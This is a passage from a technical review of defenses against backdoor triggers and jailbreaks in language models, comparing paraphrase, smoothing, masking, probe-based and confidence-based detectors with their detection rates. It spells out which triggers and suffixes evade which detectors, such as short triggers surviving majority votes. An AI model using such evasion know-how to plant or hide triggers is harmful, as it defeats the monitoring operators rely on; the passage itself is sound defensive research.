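| Synonyms | 71% / 24% | 82% / 19% | 80% / 25% |
| Triggerless | 78% / 23% | 72% / 35% | 69% / 28% |

For inserted words, the detector raised about five times as many false alarms in dialogue as in translation. A sentence has only a few good translations, all with the same meaning, but a remark in a conversation has many acceptable replies. Even without an attack, Sun and colleagues' dialogue model answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John".

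Their solution was to ask how well each answer predicts its question. They trained a second model on clean data to generate the input from the output, and used the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\Big|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\Big|,$$

where $x'$ is the altered input, $y$ and $y'$ are the two outputs and $|x|$ is the length of the input. "David" and "John" both suggest a question about a name, so the two probabilities are similar. An offensive reply that has little to do with the question predicts it poorly, and the score rises. In dialogue this method caught 97% of the attacks with inserted words and wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs.

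A safety backdoor makes the problem harder in one respect, because its output answers the request instead of being an unrelated insult. Yi and colleagues used the simpler method in their comparison of detectors for safety backdoors. They translated each prompt into German and back with Google Translate, then used BERTScore to compare the chatbot's replies to the original and back-translated prompts. They used the same chatbots, triggers and prompts as in their test of ONION. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate. Ranges cover three chatbots.

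| Trigger | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 0.822–0.862 (25–56%) | 0.823–0.953 (0–69%) |
| "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" | 0.770–0.839 (24–31%) | 0.835–0.936 (0–49%) |
| A passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.943–0.993 (55–99%) | 0.912–0.993 (46–98%) |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 0.659 (0%) | 0.899 (19%) |
| A run of digits and punctuation | 0.945 (61%) | 0.965 (87%) |
| "SpyL4bb" | 0.671 (22%) | 0.982 (100%) |
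| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 0.864 (43%) | 0.971 (81%) |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 0.913 (31%) | 0.961 (93%) |

The detector often has a respectable AUROC even where it would be useless in practice. On the chatbot Mistral, it had an AUROC of 0.823 for "SUDO" in MaliciousInstruct requests but caught no attacks at the 5% false alarm rate. Rewriting must have changed the chatbot's replies to at least one in twenty clean prompts more than its reply to any attack. Open-ended requests are a likely cause, since a user who asks for a short story will get a different one after the slightest change of wording, much as the dialogue model gave a different name.

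ONION and the paraphrase detector had trouble with different triggers. ONION caught 97% of the attacks with "SpyL4bb" in AdvBench requests, and the paraphrase detector caught 22%. ONION caught only 5% of the attacks with "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in MaliciousInstruct requests, and the paraphrase detector caught 93%. Unlike ONION, the paraphrase detector can catch a natural-looking trigger if translation disrupts it and the reply changes.

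The detector performed worst on the grammatical pattern, which Yi and colleagues tested on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.655 compared with ONION's 0.758. Detection was no easier with newer chatbots. With "SUDO" in AdvBench requests, the AUROC was 0.791 for GPT-4o and 0.851 for GPT-4o-mini, and the detector caught 25% and 38% of the attacks, respectively, at the 5% false alarm rate.

Cleaning could still work on the same chatbots despite these low figures. Yi and colleagues measured whether the detector could tell attacked prompts from clean ones, not how often the chatbot refused the rewritten request. If translation removes "SUDO" and the chatbot refuses, cleaning has worked, even if the reply changes no more than replies to harmless prompts do.

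## Does random alteration break the attack or expose it? Perturbation and smoothing

A perturbation defense changes a prompt at random, whereas a paraphrase defense tries to preserve its meaning. Jailbreak researchers expect the random changes to break an attack, so that the model refuses again. Backdoor researchers have mostly expected an attack to keep working when the text around it changes, and they treat this stability as the warning sign. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) still describes one such detector as a method for finding poisoned inputs by their stable predictions. A defender who expected the wrong outcome would miss the attack.

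### A vote among altered copies

Robey and colleagues built SmoothLLM on an observation about adversarial suffixes. They took GCG suffixes that worked in 98% of cases on Vicuna and about half of cases on Llama-2, and randomly changed some of the characters. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of a suffix brought the ASR below 1%. A defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

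1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. Alter a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, an "insert" adds random characters at scattered places, and a "patch" replaces one continuous block.
3. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each response is a jailbreak. The judge can be as simple as a list of refusal phrases.
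4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise return one of the other responses.

In symbols, the vote is

$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JB}\big(f(Q_j)\big) > \frac{1}{2}\right],$$

where $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy, $f$ the model, and $\mathrm{JB}$ equals 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

When SmoothLLM used two copies of the prompt and swapped 10% of the characters, the ASR of GCG fell from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama-2. The attack must win more than half of the votes, so with two copies a single refusal defeats it. Patches were less effective, leaving the ASR at 40% on Vicuna and 11% on Llama-2, probably because a continuous block can fall entirely within the request and miss the suffix. With swaps and more than six copies, the ASR fell below 1% on both chatbots.

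SmoothLLM was less consistent against PAIR, a method in which one language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks for another. It cut PAIR's ASR by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. A chatbot can still understand a prompt with a few altered characters, so a persuasive scenario often still works.

Random alteration also fills ordinary users' prompts with typing errors. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama-2. Heavier alteration lowers accuracy further. Cao and colleagues found that randomly dropping words also spoiled a diffusion model's answers to ordinary prompts.

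Later methods use gentler changes to reduce this drawback. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that preserve meaning, and trains a small network to choose among them. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. It points out that most other smoothing defenses against jailbreaks need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge responses, and that the operator must then protect this model too.

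### Stability as a warning sign

The detector from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, began with images. It lays other pictures over an image and checks whether the predicted class changes. An honest classifier's prediction depends on what the image shows, so a prediction that hardly moves is suspicious. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted the test to text classifiers:

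1. Make 100 copies of the text.
2. In each copy, replace 70% of the words, chosen at random, with the most distinctive words of some other clean text.
3. Classify every copy and compute the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for copy $n$.

4. Flag the text if $H$ is below a threshold chosen on clean texts.

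Entropy is low when a classifier is confident about each copy, whether or not it gives the copies the same label. A classifier that was certain of "positive" for half the copies and certain of "negative" for the rest would still score zero. The test works because scrambled text normally leaves a classifier unsure, whereas a surviving trigger makes it certain.

At a false alarm rate of 3%, the detector missed 2% of attacked film reviews. It missed 3.5% of attacked consumer complaints with one type of classifier and 0.15% with another. At a false alarm rate of 1%, these three figures rose to 7%, 20% and 6%. The film review results depended on drawing the replacement words from reviews of the opposite sentiment. Without this, the detector missed 10% at the 3% false alarm rate.

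Gao and colleagues made the triggers unusually likely to survive by putting seven trigger words into each 100-word review and ten into each 150-word complaint. If a defender replaces 70 of 100 words, at least one of seven trigger words survives in about 93% of copies, but a single trigger word survives in only 30%. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with one trigger word or one trigger sentence per text. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, STRIP missed between 1% and 88% of the attacks. They explain that once STRIP has replaced the trigger, the attacked text behaves like a clean one. This is probably also why STRIP barely worked in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

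RAP, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the text alone and adds a word to it. The reasoning starts from how an attacker trains a backdoor. A successful attack needs weights that solve roughly

$$\min_\theta \max_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(t^* + x;\, \theta),\, y_T\big),$$

where $t^*$ is the trigger, $x$ any text and $y_T$ the attacker's label. (The full objective also has a term for accuracy on clean texts.) The attacker trains on the same trigger in many different texts, always with the same label, so the classifier learns to disregard the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues put "cf" into strings of random words, and a poisoned review classifier still gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

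RAP uses this as follows:

1. Choose a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word $\hat t$.
2. Adjust the vector that represents $\hat t$, and nothing else in the model, until adding the word to clean texts lowers the probability of the protected label by a moderate amount.
3. When the classifier gives a new text the protected label, put $\hat t$ at the start and classify the text again.
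4. Flag the text if the probability falls by less than a threshold chosen on clean texts.

If $\Delta(x)$ is the fall in probability for a clean text $x$, the second step minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - \Delta(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\; \Delta(x) - c_{\text{up}}\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 1. The lower limit $c_{\text{low}}$, for example 0.1, ensures that clean texts react. The upper limit $c_{\text{up}}$ keeps the added word from being so strong that it overpowers a trigger as well.

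At a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.4% of attacks in 14 of 15 tests and 9.7% in the remaining one. It needs two predictions per text, compared with 101 for STRIP. However, the defender must be able to edit the model's word vectors and have a particular label to protect, and a chatbot has no fixed set of labels.

### Altering the string or altering its surroundings

Suppose that random changes touch the attack string in a share $h$ of the copies, and that the attack then fails with probability $d$. When the changes touch only the surrounding text, it fails with probability $e$. The attack therefore fails on a share

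$$r = h\,d + (1-h)\,e$$

of all copies. SmoothLLM needs $r$ to be above one half. STRIP needs it to be close to zero.

Both can be right about their own attacks. A GCG suffix makes up about half of a short prompt, so $h$ is close to 1, and $d$ is high because the search found one exact sequence of characters. Training on many different texts gives a trigger a low $e$, and if the trigger is short, $h$ is low too. Length doesn't matter for RAP, because it adds a word at the start of the text, which normally leaves the trigger intact and makes $h$ zero.

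However, strings that nobody planted can also have a low $e$. An attacker who wants a universal suffix optimizes it over many requests, much as a poisoner trains a trigger on many texts, so the suffix should also keep working when the request changes. If a string keeps working when the text around it changes, that is better evidence that it is universal than that somebody planted it.

The length of the attack string strongly affects the outcome of a vote. Suppose a defense changes each character with a probability of 10% and seven copies vote. Suppose also that one changed character disables the attack string and changes elsewhere have no effect, so $d = 1$ and $e = 0$. The attack fails if at least one character of the string is changed in at least four copies.

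| Illustration: attack string | Characters | Copies in which changes reach the string | Chance that the attack loses the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 2 | 19% | 3% |
| "SUDO" | 4 | 34% | 19% |
| "SpyL4bb" | 7 | 52% | 55% |
| "I watched 3D movies" | 19 | 86% | 99% |
| An adversarial suffix | 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Voting weakens the defense against "cf". Running the model on a single altered copy would stop the attack 19% of the time, while the vote stops it 3% of the time. A majority vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so adding copies helps the defender when $r$ is above one half and helps the attacker when it is below. To alter "cf" in half of the copies, the defense would have to change about 29% of all characters. With 20% changed, the chatbots that Robey and colleagues tested already treated some prompts as nonsense.

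A stricter rule would refuse whenever any copy produces a refusal. In the illustration, this would stop "cf" 77% of the time, but one accidental refusal would also block an ordinary user. Robey and colleagues used a threshold this strict in one variant of SmoothLLM. It protected about as well against GCG and PAIR, but they did not try it on triggers.

Some attacks may also evade both approaches. An attack that fails on 30% of the copies still wins a majority vote, but the model's outputs may vary too much across the copies for STRIP to flag the input.

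Adversarial suffixes are fragile, but one changed character does not disable all of them, so assuming that it does favors the defender. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the ASR of GCG suffixes on Llama-2 falls as more characters change. Their fitted curve for scattered replacements gives an ASR of about 21% after one changed character and 4% after six, and levels off just above 1%. When the changed characters form a continuous block, about 10% of attacks still succeed after ten changes.

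Triggers may withstand random changes better than the table assumes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving a trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference. Backdoored models can also respond to words other than the trigger, so one might respond to "cg" as it does to "cf". A random change could then alter the trigger without disabling it. This would make the vote even less effective against short triggers than the table suggests, and longer triggers could survive it.

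### Masking a few words at a time

UniGuardian, the detector from Lin and colleagues, looks for a few words that matter far more than the rest, which is the pattern that Proposition 1 describes. It neither votes nor looks for stability:

1. Let the model answer the prompt.
2. For a prompt of $L$ words, make $2L$ copies and mask about $L^{0.3}$ random words in each. A prompt of 118 words has 236 copies with four words masked in each.
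3. Give the model each masked copy followed by the original answer, and measure how much the masking changes the logits along that answer:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2.$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L_{i,j}$ is the logits for the $j$-th token given masked copy $i$, and $L_{b,j}$ is the same logits given the unmasked prompt. The function $\sigma$ maps each logit to the range from 0 to 1, and the squared difference covers the whole vocabulary.

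4. Convert each $S_i$ into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for that prompt. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

This method is well suited to detecting a one-word trigger. In the 118-word prompt, about eight of the 236 copies mask the trigger, and those eight should stand out. SmoothLLM would instead take a majority vote, which those eight would lose.

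Lin and colleagues compared the detectors on the apologizing chatbots from their ONION test. They had planted each trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, by training a small add-on called an adapter and by training all the weights. The table gives the AUROC, with ranges across film reviews, open-ended questions and text messages.

| Trigger and training | SmoothLLM | RAP | UniGuardian |
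|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", adapter | 0.587–0.646 | 0.783–0.925 | 0.960–0.999 |
| "cf", all weights | 0.580–0.619 | 0.519–0.618 | 0.936–0.991 |
| "I watched 3D movies", adapter | 0.646–0.942 | 0.498–0.596 | 0.960–0.997 |
| "I watched 3D movies", all weights | 0.956–0.991 | 0.611–0.820 | 0.994–0.998 |

SmoothLLM did better on the longer trigger, as the voting illustration suggests. RAP lost most of the accuracy it had on text classifiers. It did best on "cf" planted with an adapter, but its accuracy was close to chance on the phrase planted the same way.

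SmoothLLM's figures are hard to interpret because the planted output was an apology. Lin and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with its original list of refusal phrases, which includes "I'm sorry". The list is meant to identify failed jailbreaks, but in these tests an apology meant that the attack had succeeded. The low figures for "cf" may therefore come partly from a mismatch between the judge and the backdoor. A safety backdoor would be a fairer test, since a copy with a broken trigger should then produce a refusal, but Lin and colleagues did not include one.

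An apology in reply to a harmless question is also easy to notice. Lin and colleagues showed a language model the prompt and the reply and asked it whether to allow the prompt, which gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.96. UniGuardian still did better, but this task was easier than detecting a backdoor whose output looks normal.

In every test, Lin and colleagues discarded prompts on which the attack had failed. This is defensible because an operator mainly needs to catch attacks that work. But the AUROC therefore describes only triggers that were controlling the output, and detection is harder in papers that keep the failed attacks.

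The tests on "adversarial attacks" provide little evidence about GCG because they used short tags with ordinary meanings instead of long gibberish suffixes. Lin and colleagues thought gradient searches required too much computation, so they appended sentiment tags instead. For example, the tag "#Disappointed" made a model classify a favorable film review as negative. On these inputs, SmoothLLM's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, and UniGuardian's was between 0.75 and 0.81.

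UniGuardian might even do worse on suffixes than on short triggers. In a 40-word prompt with a 20-word suffix, masking three random words alters the suffix in about 88% of copies. If nearly every copy disrupts the attack, the average mostly reflects disrupted copies, so none of them necessarily has a high z-score. SmoothLLM, by contrast, fails when too few copies disrupt the attack.

On a public collection of jailbreak prompts, the two detectors' scores were closer. SmoothLLM's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 across four models, and UniGuardian's from 0.83 to 0.87. On human-written jailbreaks from the HarmBench test set, UniGuardian scored 0.96 to 0.99.

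Prompt length may have contributed to the HarmBench result. UniGuardian takes the highest of $2L$ scores, and the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the maximum would average about 2.2 standard deviations for a 20-word prompt and 3.5 for a 1,235-word prompt, even if neither contained an attack. Human-written jailbreaks are often long, so they could score higher than short clean prompts because of their length alone. Length affects the backdoor tests less because the triggers add at most four words.

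Lin and colleagues also tested redundant triggers, which should be hard to detect by masking. Either "cf" or "bb" activated the backdoor, and a third of the attacked prompts contained both, yet UniGuardian's AUROC was at least 0.98 on all three kinds of prompt. To average 0.98, it must have reached about 0.95 on prompts with both triggers, even if it was perfect on prompts with one. In a 40-word prompt, the chance that at least one copy masks both words is only about 27%. Masking one trigger must therefore change the logits noticeably even when the chatbot would still apologize. RAP's AUROC in the same test was between 0.57 and 0.64.

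UniGuardian gets this sensitivity from the logits, so an operator who receives only text from another company's chatbot cannot run it. That operator could still use SmoothLLM, which needs only text. UniGuardian's extra copies also take time to process. In one test on a 70-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues reduced the time per prompt from 43 to 15 seconds by processing the copies alongside the answer. SmoothLLM took 39 seconds.

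### What certified smoothing guarantees

Smoothing appeals to researchers partly because it can come with a certificate, a proof that attacks within stated limits will fail, or fail with at least a stated probability. The proof depends on assumptions about the attack, which differ between jailbreaks and backdoors.

For suffixes, Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Consider a prompt of $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and a defense that changes $M$ characters at random. The chance that at least $k$ of the changes fall in the suffix is

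$$\alpha = 1 - \binom{m}{M}^{-1}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i},$$

leaving aside the small chance that a random replacement equals the original character. The defense succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the $N$ copies. If $X$ is the number of copies on which it fails, the probability of success is

$$\Pr\big[X \geq N/2\big], \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N,\, \alpha).$$

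The arithmetic is sound, but few suffixes are strictly $k$-unstable, as the gradual decline on Llama-2 shows. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a suffix with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and turns the result into a lower bound. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defense changes 10% of the prompt. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ten copies guarantee that the defense succeeds at least 95% of the time.

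If the attack string in this prompt is "cf" instead and a single change disables it, the same formula gives a success rate below 3%. The certificate is still valid for the trigger, but it guarantees almost no protection. A defender also cannot measure $k$ and $\varepsilon$ for a secret trigger.

Even for suffixes there is a further weakness, because $\varepsilon$ is defined for one suffix while the measured curve averages over many. If a few suffixes that withstand perturbation account for most of the surviving attacks, their own $\varepsilon$ is much higher than the average, and running more copies will not stop them.

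He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, sought a certificate for backdoors. In their scenario, someone downloads a pretrained model with a hidden backdoor and fine-tunes it as a text classifier. The aim is for this classifier to give a triggered text $x'$ the same label that a classifier with no poisoning in its history would give the clean text $x$:

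$$f(x';\,\theta') = f(x;\,\theta) \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ by at most } RL \text{ token edits}.$$

$\theta'$ are the weights with the poisoned training history, $\theta$ are the clean weights, $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, and $R$ is the certified radius, the share of tokens an attacker may edit. SmoothLLM's analysis doesn't need to compare $\theta'$ with $\theta$ because it takes the model as given.

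Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing adds noise to the weights as well as the text:

1. At each step of fine-tuning, limit the size of the weights and add a little random noise to the layers nearest the output.
2. Make 20 copies of the finished classifier, each with its own noise.
3. For each incoming text, search for the segments in which small edits change the classifier's output most, since they may contain a trigger.
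4. Randomize those segments more heavily than the rest and let the 20 classifiers vote.

The search in step 3 and UniGuardian both rely on the large effect of altering the trigger itself. Backdoor researchers therefore don't always look for stability, and a method can first find the sensitive words and then concentrate the random changes on them.

The proof assumes that the smoothed classifier labels clean texts as an unpoisoned one would. When fine-tuning has fully converged, the label of a text with an $n$-token trigger is certified if

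$$\underline{p} - \big(1 - \omega^{\,n}\big) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a cautious estimate of the probability that one of the voting classifiers chooses the right label, and $\omega$ is the chance that the randomization changes a given trigger token. The term in brackets is the chance that some part of the trigger survives.

Longer triggers are harder to neutralize with this defense. In the analysis of SmoothLLM, changing a few characters disables a suffix, so random changes easily disable a long one. Here the defense has to change every token of the trigger, which becomes less likely as the trigger grows. If $\omega$ is 0.9, no vote can certify a trigger of more than six tokens. With 20 classifiers and 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote can certify at most four. "cf" is well within this limit, but a string as long as a GCG suffix far exceeds it.

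The defense gave modest protection when He and colleagues tested it against three ways of planting a backdoor on three classification tasks. With the defense, the ASR on BERT was between 19% and 45%. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it was between 24% and 27% for the attack that had been hardest to stop. Both kinds of smoothing helped. For that attack on film reviews, the ASR on BERT was 45% with the full method, 49% without the targeted changes to the text and 51% without the noise in the weights.

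He and colleagues also report that, on average, classifications of film reviews stayed correct when up to 35% of the tokens changed. That is difficult to reconcile with an attack success rate of 45%. Ordinary errors explain part of the discrepancy, since the protected classifier mislabeled 18% of clean reviews. To explain the rest, either the assumption about clean behavior often fails or the measured radii are not worst-case guarantees.

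Their comparison also included RAP, which left an ASR of 61–68% on film reviews. Yang and colleagues had found that RAP missed at most 9% of attacks on such reviews, even after further fine-tuning on clean data. The two papers used different reviews and measures, but a gap this large makes it risky to rank detectors from one paper's results.

Adding noise to the weights requires a copy of the model, and the guarantee applies only to classifiers with a fixed set of labels. It does not cover a chatbot with a safety backdoor, because a refusal can take many forms, so there is no single correct label to certify.

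## Do detectors that watch the model's response carry over?

Filters, paraphrasing and random alteration all depend on properties of the attack string, such as its length, wording or fragility. A detector that looks for signs of an attack in the model's replies can depend much less on these properties. It should work on both jailbreaks and backdoors if both change the replies in the same way. Jailbreaks and safety backdoors both stop the model from refusing, but only some backdoors make it recite a memorized text.

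### Testing each prompt with a second harmful request

BEAT, the detector from Yi and colleagues, uses a harmful request as a probe, for example a request for a program that can hack into a government database. A safety-trained chatbot refuses the probe. It normally still refuses when a user's prompt follows the probe, whether that prompt is harmless or another harmful request. But if the prompt contains the trigger of a safety backdoor, the chatbot becomes much less likely to refuse. BEAT uses this as follows:

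1. Try ten candidate probes in advance and keep the one that gets the most consistent replies, which normally means that the model almost always refuses it.
2. Sample ten replies to the probe alone, and store the first ten words of each.
3. When a prompt arrives, attach it to the end of the probe and sample ten more openings.
4. Turn each opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how far the new set is from the stored one.
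5. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance comes from pairing each stored opening with a new one so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall:

$$D(x) = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of replies in each set, $v_i$ are the vectors for the probe alone, $v'_i$ are those for the probe with prompt $x$ attached, $\pi$ is the pairing and $d$ is the difference in meaning between two openings. Suppose two refusals differ by 0.1, and a refusal and a compliant opening by 0.9. If all ten new replies are refusals, the score is 0.1. If eight are compliant, the score is 0.74. A string that makes the model comply with the probe in only two of ten replies scores 0.26, which may be hard to tell from a clean prompt.

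The probe has to be a harmful question because a trigger hardly changes the answer to a harmless one. The first ten words of the reply are enough because a refusal normally comes at the start. Longer samples made detection slightly worse because they included the model's reasons for refusing, which vary more.

Watching for lost refusals also avoids a problem with detectors that edit the user's prompt and measure how the reply changes. Yi and colleagues tested one that deletes each word in turn and looks for the largest change in the reply. On average, it caught only 20–37% of safety-backdoor attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Inputs without a trigger also produce large changes, because deleting the one dangerous word from an ordinary harmful request can turn a refusal into an answer.

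BEAT had an average AUROC of 0.996 on the same backdoors. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 100% of the attacks, including those using "SUDO" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", which ONION mostly missed. When Yi and colleagues chose the threshold from a separate set of harmless prompts, as an operator would have to, BEAT still caught 99–100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5–8% of clean inputs.

BEAT detected the grammatical trigger less reliably, perhaps because joining two requests can disturb the sentence structure that activates the backdoor. Its AUROC was 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three, still far better than ONION or the paraphrase detector.

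BEAT's extra cost is ten short replies per prompt, which took 0.67 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when generated together.

### From triggers to jailbreaks

Yi and colleagues also tested BEAT as a jailbreak detector on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with no planted backdoor. They used universal GCG suffixes, GCG suffixes made for individual requests, and in-context templates of harmful questions with compliant answers.

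| Attack | AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Safety backdoors, average over several other models | 0.996 | 100% |
| In-context templates | 0.988 | 95.9% |
| Universal GCG suffixes | 0.970 | 84.7% |
| Request-specific GCG suffixes | 0.910 | 54.7% |

The AUROC overstates how well detection transferred. An operator who allowed 5% false alarms would miss about one in seven universal suffixes and almost half of the request-specific ones. This 30-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The percentages are consistent with samples of 72 universal and 95 request-specific attacks, and at those sizes the gap is several times the expected sampling error.

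Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to universal strings being "natural triggers", which should also stop the model from refusing the probe. That fits the order of the results but doesn't explain why BEAT caught more than half of the request-specific suffixes.

One possible reason is that BEAT measures only whether the opening of the reply differs from the usual refusal, not whether the model answers the probe. The combined prompt still contains the attacker's request, so the model might ignore the probe and begin "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of that request. BEAT would flag this reply even though the suffix had not made the model answer the probe. Sorting the replies by which request they answered would show how much of the detection depends on universality.

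*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks as they change, describes a stricter version of the same idea. Its detector attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten fixed harmful requests, each asking for a different kind of harm, and flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five of the ten kinds. A jailbreak that works only on the attacker's original request would not meet this condition, so the detector is aimed at universal jailbreaks. It should also catch the trigger of a safety backdoor, which by design unlocks almost any harmful request. Although the two detectors come from different fields, both rely on an attack string working on more than one request.

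In BEAT's transfer test, some of the drop from 100% to 85% may come from the model and not from the kind of attack, because the jailbreak test used Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chatbot, and the backdoor tests used other models. Planting "SUDO" in Vicuna and repeating the test would separate the two effects. Yi and colleagues also kept only jailbreaks that had already succeeded on the model, and they did not test attackers who search for new strings while BEAT is running. None of the three attacks was a role-play scenario, which perplexity filters miss most often. BEAT might handle a scenario written around one request as it handles a request-specific suffix, and a reusable persona as it handles a universal suffix.

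### Backdoors that leave refusals alone

BEAT does not carry over to every backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of BEAT on six models with a classical backdoor, in which tokens such as "cf" made the model mislabel film reviews or news articles. BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Its AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.93, but it caught only 1% of the attacks even on the model with the highest AUROC.

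The survey attributes the failure to the kind of backdoor, because a trigger that changes a label need not affect refusals. That is probably right, since Yi and colleagues designed BEAT only for safety backdoors. But the six models were also base models, which lack the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a model already answers the probe without the trigger, the trigger has no refusal to remove. This could also explain the failure, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

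Even on safety backdoors, BEAT caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of attacks, depending on the backdoor and the set of harmful requests (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*).

### Replies the model has memorized

*ConfGuard* looks for a sign that the poisoning itself produces. In ordinary text, the probability of a model's next token falls wherever several continuations would make sense. When a backdoored model outputs a planted sentence, only one continuation is likely at each step, so the probabilities stay high. *ConfGuard* calls this run of high-probability tokens a "sequence lock".

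ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the reply and reports a backdoor. It needs no second model or extra replies, so in tests it increased the running time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds per reply.

Repetition during training probably causes the lock. If a training set has $|D|$ examples, an attacker poisons a share $\lambda$ of them with the same output, and training passes over the data $E$ times, the model sees that output

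$$F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poisoning, this is 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean example only three times. Earlier research on memorization cited in the paper found that a model was very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

Because ConfGuard ignores the prompt, it can detect triggers that input filters miss. The table shows results for a Llama model trained on ordinary chat data. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught and, after the slash, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. For ONION, an attack counted as caught if deleting suspicious words stopped the planted output.

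| Trigger | ONION | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54% / 0% | 99% / 5% |
| Grammatical pattern | 7% / 2% | 99% / 5% |
| Biblical style | 8% / 2% | 100% / 5% |
| Shakespearean style | 9% / 4% | 100% / 6% |
| Poetic style | 20% / 7% | 99% / 4% |

The table includes only attacks that produced the complete planted output. Across three models and three datasets, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to nearly 100% of these attacks. Its false alarm rate varied more. On a set of commonsense questions, it wrongly flagged an average of 19% of clean inputs for the model Qwen. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these or similar questions in earlier training and so was unusually sure of its answers.

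The planted outputs were always fixed strings: a message with a web link, a piece of web page code, or a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. The paper reports no tests on jailbreak prompts or on safety backdoors with free-form answers.

ConfGuard probably would not detect jailbreaks or safety backdoors. A jailbroken model writes a different answer to each request, and its training did not include thousands of copies of any of those answers. The same is true of many safety backdoors. Yi and colleagues trained their poisoned models on each compliant answer only five times, compared with 3,000 in the example above. ConfGuard might also raise false alarms on a safety-trained chatbot, because a stock refusal is a fixed text that training repeats many times.

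The closest evidence on jailbreaks suggests that confidence can move in the opposite direction. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with two kinds of jailbreak on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the model's confidence in the first token of its reply was lower for jailbreaks. The paper's detector widens this gap by putting an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt, which raises confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It then flags prompts for which confidence stays low.

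The confidence of one token is weak evidence about ten consecutive tokens, so this result does not test ConfGuard. A jailbroken model could have low confidence at the point where it either complies or refuses, then high confidence in the tokens that follow. Still, the result does not support using high confidence as a warning sign for both jailbreaks and backdoors.

### Harm classifiers

A simpler approach is to check whether the prompt or the reply contains something harmful. Llama-Guard from Meta and Granite-Guardian from IBM are language models fine-tuned to do this, using a fixed list of harmful categories. Lin and colleagues tested both on the apologizing chatbots and gave each detector the prompt together with the reply.

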